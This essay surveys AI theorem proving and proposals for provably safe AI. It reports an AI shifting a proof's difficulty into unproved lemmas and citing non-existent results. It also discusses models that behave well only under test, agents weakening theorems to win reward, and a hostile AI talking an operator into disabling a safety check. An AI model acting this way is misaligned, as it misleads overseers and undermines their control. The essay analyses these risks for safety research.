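Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. It would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI capabilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He said he would raise both by less if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and did not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

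A move from 30% to 50% is large for a single contest. It implies that a gold is about 2.3 times as likely in a world headed for a hard takeoff as in one that is not. Christiano himself cautioned that few people had worked on theorem proving, so there was no trend to extrapolate, and that a surprise in a neglected field is weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many companies compete. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

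Some of the surprise also came from poor initial forecasts. Christiano at first thought a gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds and without any news about AI. Other forecasters made a similar correction. Mowshowitz reproduces a series of median forecasts for the first AI gold, which moved from 2043 to 2029 between July 2021 and July 2022, two years before AlphaProof's silver. Christiano also thought AI had improved quickly. In his comment on Manifold, he placed public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

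He had mainly worried about a traditional theorem prover getting lucky in a year with many mechanical problems. The 2025 problems were favorable, but the winners included general language models, whose success is harder to dismiss as a narrow trick. But the best AI scores rose from 28 to 35 to 42 points over three successive years, which looks fairly gradual. The contests differed in difficulty and the systems in design, so this is also weak evidence. It seems reasonable to take the gold as a sign that powerful AI may come sooner, and to keep roughly the same view of how likely a hard takeoff is.

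### A language model that learns from Lean's errors

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaProof Nexus, DeepMind's newer system, on hundreds of open problems. Unlike olympiad problems, whose setters already know a solution, open problems may have no solution, or none that current methods can reach.

The simplest version of Nexus is a language model in a loop with Lean. It receives a Lean file that states a theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean accepts `sorry` as a placeholder for any missing step. The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the file and Lean tries to compile it. If compilation fails, the model reads the error message and tries again. If a round ends with gaps still in the proof, the model adds a note on what it has learned, and the next round starts from the annotated file.

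The full version adds AlphaProof as a tool. Gemini can send it a gap and get back a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. The full version also keeps a shared pool of unfinished attempts. Lean can only check whether a proof is complete, not how promising an unfinished one is, so a cheaper Gemini model compares the attempts for plausibility, clarity and novelty. These comparisons produce ratings, like those of chess players, that the search uses to choose which attempts to build on.

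The researchers ran the full version on 353 open problems from the catalog of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and it solved nine. One of them, problem 125, concerns two sets of whole numbers: those whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether, as N grows, the share of numbers up to N that are the sum of one number from each set stays above some positive level. There are more than enough pairs for this to be possible, but many pairs give the same sum.

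The question had been open since 1996, and the answer is no. In a run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, Gemini guessed the answer and split the proof into parts. AlphaProof proved all the parts except the main one. Gemini then used the fact that the ratio of a power of 3 to a power of 4 can be very close to 1 to break that part into three smaller claims, all of which AlphaProof proved.

Nexus also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. It settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about fifteen years. It also chose the step sizes for an optimization algorithm and proved how fast the algorithm converges with them.

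Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars. That figure excludes the 344 failures, although nobody knew beforehand which problems would be solved. The nine successes come from seven numbered problems, two of which have two parts each, and two of the nine are variants of the main question. Still, two of the questions had been open for 56 years.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran simpler versions on the same nine problems. The basic loop, without AlphaProof or the shared pool, solved all nine. The full version was two to five times cheaper on the two problems where the added components helped most, but it cost about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none of the problems, and the basic loop with smaller Gemini models also solved none. The comparison covers only problems that the full version had already solved, so it cannot show how many of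 the 353 the basic loop would have solved. But it suggests that most of the system's ability now comes from a strong general model corrected by Lean. The researchers expect the full version's remaining advantage to shrink as language models improve.

The failures are a good argument for continuing to check proofs in Lean. Gemini often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into a helper lemma that merely reworded the theorem, then left that lemma unproved. Explicit instructions did not stop this. In other cases it left a lemma unproved because it was supposedly an established result, but the result turned out not to exist. A referee might miss either failure in a long prose proof, whereas Lean code has a visible `sorry` wherever a proof was left out.

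### Open problems with the wrong statement

Nexus sometimes proved something other than the intended problem. Erdős problems 125 and 741(i) both ask about the "density" of a set, which has several meanings when the share of numbers in the set keeps fluctuating. The Lean versions used one meaning, and Nexus found proofs that exposed the mismatch with the intended problems. After people changed the statements to "lower density" and "upper density", Nexus solved the corrected versions too.

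A problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two families of functions are the same. Nexus settled the question for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample for that case, which the researchers stated in Lean and Nexus proved correct.

The Erdős statements came from a public collection that *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes. It holds 7,559 statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations. More than four fifths of these were errors in translating accurate, explicit text. In others, the original text was flawed. For example, attempts to formalize Erdős problem 978 showed that the published question omitted several necessary conditions.

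People with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every new statement. Contributors also add small test theorems, such as checks that a definition gives the right result in an easy case. AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to prove or disprove everything in the collection. When one of them succeeds on an open problem, it is usually because the Lean statement is wrong.

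A flawed statement does not always invalidate the result. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove Erdős problem 124 from its statement in the collection, which turned out to contain an unintended assumption. An extra assumption can make a theorem easier than the real problem, but Aristotle's proof never used this one, so it holds without it.

A correct statement also doesn't guarantee a new result. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats originality as separate from correctness and from faithfulness to the intended problem. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, which Aristotle formalized. One of the problems had already appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026).

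Later in 2026, formal proofs became far too long for anyone to read. Anthropic completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and Axiom completed one for the classification of finite simple groups in October. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge found in November with Anthropic's model Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean.

People can still dispute the statement that such a proof establishes. In September, OpenAI released a Lean proof, about 230,000 lines long, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Liu, critics questioned whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI took an existing statement from the collection and made only technical changes to it. This makes it unlikely that anyone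 tailored the statement to fit the proof, but the original could still contain a mistake.

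## Verified software and proposals for provably safe AI

Formal verification means proving, as a mathematical theorem, that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do or must never do. Some AI safety researchers want to extend this to AI systems. When they set out their plans in 2023 and 2024, verification was too expensive even for most ordinary software. The operating system core seL4 was a famous success, but verifying its code, only about 8,700 lines, took experts years, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) recall in *The proof is in the spec*.

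### Computers that demand a proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose that powerful hardware run only programs that come with a proof of safety. They start from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s, where a program comes with a formal proof that it meets a stated specification and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They would extend the idea to physical devices. A graphics chip would run only certified AI programs, and a DNA synthesizer would make only sequences that come with a proof of safety.

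In this plan, AI is allowed to discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs, but not to write the proof checker. People keep control of the specification, and AI helps them make it complete. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought that AI provers were not yet good enough but soon would be.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that most deployed systems will not be neural networks, because the insides of a language model look "far too messy" to verify easily. A network would learn how to do a task, then researchers or another AI would extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They don't expect the rewritten program to be slower, since they think the great strength of neural networks is in learning a task, not in performing it.

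"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that building AI to provably meet human-specified requirements is the only path to controllable AI that is guaranteed to work. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate it, and a hostile AI might find that sequence. The argument is right about whether a proof exists, but the shortest proof could be far too long for anyone to find, so a system without a known proof may still be safe. It also applies only to the formal model of the computer, and an attacker may exploit something the model leaves out.

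### Guaranteed safe AI

The following year, both men joined a larger group to write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which gave a more general definition. David Dalrymple was then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which set up the Safeguarded AI programme to pursue this approach. The group wants dangerous AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and argues that testing alone cannot show that they do. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system might also recognize a test and behave well only during it.

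A guaranteed safe AI system needs three things:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects.
- A verifier, which produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee typically has the form "in model W, the chance that the system violates specification S is at most ε." A traditional proof of correctness is the case where ε is zero.

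Suppose a tank holds 100 liters, and a valve shuts off the inflow one minute after the level reaches 90. The specification is that the tank never overflows. In the world model, the valve always works and at most 2 liters flow in per minute. The level can then rise to at most 90 + 2 × 1 = 92 liters, so the system meets its specification with ε = 0.

Real cases are much harder, so Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by ambition. Their scale for world models runs from no model, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that provably follow from the laws of physics. The scale for specifications ends with a complete account of what people might want in every situation, which nobody expects to write soon.

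AI provers are relevant to the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that formal proofs were hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, but hoped that machine learning would make this much easier, and cited AlphaGeometry among the early signs. Their definition also allows the AI system itself to be a black box, as long as the verifier can show that each output is safe.

### The Signal proof

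On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Code had proved key security properties of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. This is the biggest test so far of whether AI can make it practical to verify real software. Versions of Signal's protocol also protect WhatsApp, Google Messages and Messenger. Tegmark and Omohundro had named encrypted messaging as a good early target, and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation has a separate project, Signal Shot, to verify Signal in Lean.

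When two people start a chat, their devices agree on a secret key through a handshake called PQXDH. A mechanism called the Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the key as they exchange messages, to limit the damage if someone steals a key. Earlier messages should stay secret (forward secrecy), and the conversation should become secure again after a while (post-compromise security). *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves both properties, along with authentication and the secrecy of the handshake.

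Researchers and several AI models turned Signal's security goals into specifications in Lean, and people reviewed every specification, according to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026). The team also needed a formal description of what each machine instruction does on a 64-bit ARM processor. Gemini agents then wrote the proofs, and Lean's kernel checked them against the approved specifications.

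The theorems are about compiled code, the instructions that the processor carries out. This is harder than verifying the source code, but nobody has to trust the compiler that translates it. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* that the program contained about 140,000 instructions. Five people directed the agents, and the project took four weeks.

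Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the proofs contain about 6.5 million lines of Lean, or roughly 46 lines per instruction. DeepMind's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives the total as "over three million lines" in its summary. The figures don't strictly conflict, but DeepMind has not explained the gap, and the smaller one may be an older or narrower count.

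The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description whose accuracy the kernel cannot check. This number matters more than the other two for deciding whether to trust the result. At 1/250 the length of the proofs, these lines are short enough for a team of experts to read, but they are still a lot for people to get right. Tegmark and Omohundro had thought it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That requirement may be easy to write as a sentence, but connecting it to real machine code takes far more work.

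### Two old bugs and some large exclusions

A weak specification is easy to satisfy, so the team tested whether theirs could detect real mistakes. They reintroduced two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago into test copies of the program. One saved an insecure session, and the other broke the check on a public key when two devices reconnected. In both cases, AlphaProof Code proved that the altered program violated a security theorem. This is good evidence that the specifications can detect some real mistakes. But both bugs were already known, and two are too few to show how many unknown bugs the specifications would catch.

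The agents found no new flaws in the parts of Signal they covered, but Antipov reports that they found 15 gaps and errors in earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, a related mechanism.

The team verified a small command-line program for one-to-one messaging, built with Signal's code library. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover only part of the library and leave out key generation, group chats, the phone apps, the use of several devices on one account, and leaks through timing or power consumption. Some of these gaps matter in practice. For example, attackers have read people's chats by linking an extra device to the account, without breaking the encryption.

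The proofs assume that the basic cryptographic methods are secure, which is standard because nobody knows how to prove it outright. They also only partly cover quantum computers. One set of proofs assumes that encrypted data can be read only with the right key, and covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum attacker. A more realistic set, which allows for attackers who compute with the encrypted data itself, covers only ordinary computers.

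DeepMind has not said what the project cost. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of its leaders, told Wired that there is "a long distance to go" before the method can reach all the world's software. Signal was also well studied, which helped the team. Cryptographers had already worked out what a secure messaging protocol should guarantee, and the team could build on earlier verification done without AI.

### Shallower proofs for many programs

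Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had published a project with much wider coverage but a simpler specification. With the company Theorem, it used Claude to verify parts of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which are programs that run a library's code on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these tests would never crash, misuse memory or fail a built-in check on any input under 64 megabytes. Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

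Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and that Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. But a program can run without crashing and still give wrong answers. Anthropic could cover so many libraries partly because "does not crash" means much the same for each, so nobody had to work out what each library was supposed to do.

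Together, the two projects largely confirm the prediction about AI provers. Finding proofs was once the hardest part of verification, and it is becoming much easier. People also don't have to trust the AI that found a proof, because a checker verifies it. This is valuable for safety because a company that suspects its model of hiding flaws in the code it writes could demand a proof with every program. A dishonest model would then have to satisfy the same checker as an honest one, though it could still exploit anything the specification left out.

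### Nobody can yet specify "harmless"

Signal's designers could specify what they wanted in terms that cryptographers had already defined precisely, but "causes no harm" has no comparable definition. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. It could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying that would take a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

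One reply is to replace harm with something easier to define. A self-driving car can have rules about collisions and traffic law, and an AI system that designs drugs can have a limit on how toxic its molecules may be. The car is the better example because, as Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note, even perfect knowledge of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic. That depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data. Narrow specifications like these could prevent many accidents, but they would help little with a general-purpose assistant, the kind of system that worries most safety researchers.

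Another suggestion is to let a neural network judge whether a situation counts as harmful, and to write only the surrounding logic by hand. The proof would then be only as good as the network's judgment. A capable AI system searching for permitted actions could easily find ones the network had misjudged.

AI can also help write specifications, as it did for Signal, but it makes mistakes that are hard to spot. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that verifies software, describe research on specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a verification tool. Some of these specifications accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem. Human reviewers in the Signal project could guard against this because they knew what the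 theorems should look like. Reviewers of a formal definition of harm would have nothing as definite to compare it with.

### When the world model is wrong

Suppose a pipe bursts and water flows into the tank at 12 liters a minute instead of 2. The valve works as designed, but the level reaches 90 + 12 × 1 = 102 liters and the tank overflows. The proof is still correct for the model, but the model's inflow rate was wrong.

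Critics of provably safe AI think that this will happen with any realistic model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove a real AI system would keep to its original goals. He adds that the relevance of a proof based on current physics "might go out the window when physics next gets revised." His point about physics seems the weaker of the two. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and a failure such as a burst pipe is consistent with known physics. Problems are more likely to come from equipment and people than from errors in physics.

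Even software is hard to model faithfully. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which language models wrote formal models of real programs. The results had almost perfect syntax but matched the actual code only about 46% of the time. When researchers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a widely used database, it produced essentially a textbook version of the algorithm Etcd is based on. The Signal team avoided this problem by working from machine instructions, whose effects are precisely defined, but nobody has an equivalent description of a city or an economy.

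Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For the tank, an engineer could allow for any inflow up to 12 liters a minute. The safety proof then fails, but lowering the trigger from 90 liters to 85 fixes it, because the level now stops at 97. This leaves a little capacity unused. The method is ordinary good engineering, and it works well when somebody knows the worst case.

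When nobody does, the uncertainty has to become a probability. In a simple example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, so a property proved in the model holds in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step lasts a minute, the guarantee for a year is about 59% when ε is one in a million and 99.95% when ε is one in a billion. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on a number that no prover can supply and that has to come from measurement or judgment. A measured failure rate is also little use against an adversary, who will look for situations in which the model is wrong.

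Proponents of provably safe AI also argue that an AI system could take over the world only if it could make complicated plans that reliably work, which would require an accurate model of the world. If such a system is possible, then so is a sufficiently accurate world model. This is a fair answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. But the AI's model might exist only inside a neural network, where nobody could check it. An attacking AI would also need to be right only about the plan it carries out, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do.

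Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage over an informal argument, because other people can examine the assumption about the inflow and object to it, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true.

### A verified program around an unverified model

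Neither the Signal project nor the Anthropic project proved anything about the behavior of a neural network. Programmers write ordinary software in parts, each with a purpose, and usually have some reason to think each part works, so a proof can follow the same structure. Training a large network produces billions of numbers, with no similar account of what each part is for or why it should work.

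Tegmark and Omohundro propose translating the network into readable code, and they suggest two ways to do it. An AI could write out its own knowledge as code, but they admit that this may require human-level intelligence, so it might work only after the systems it was meant to control already exist. A second AI could instead extract the algorithms from the first one's trained network, which would automate the field of mechanistic interpretability. They thought the field was advancing quickly, but in 2023 it still relied mainly on people using hand-crafted techniques.

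Verifying the software around the network is more practical than verifying the network itself. The AI proposes an action, and a small verified program allows it only if it comes with a proof that it meets the specification. Suppose an AI runs the plant that contains the tank. It can suggest any pumping schedule, and the verified program rejects every schedule that could push the level above 100 liters. Even an incompetent or hostile AI cannot cause an overflow through the pumps as long as the model of the plant is right.

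It might still cause one by sending the operator a message that persuades him to switch off the safety program. A check on pumping schedules does not cover messages, and a rule that rejects dangerous messages would need a definition of harm, which is still missing. A plant controller doesn't need to send messages, but sending them is most of what a general assistant does.

Verified software could still make an AI system much easier to contain. Companies use restricted environments, access controls and logs to limit what AI agents can do. These are ordinary programs, and their specifications can be fairly clear. For example, a specification might require that a process never read files outside its own folder or change the record of its own actions. AI provers can probably help most here in the near future, because the work closely resembles what they have already done.
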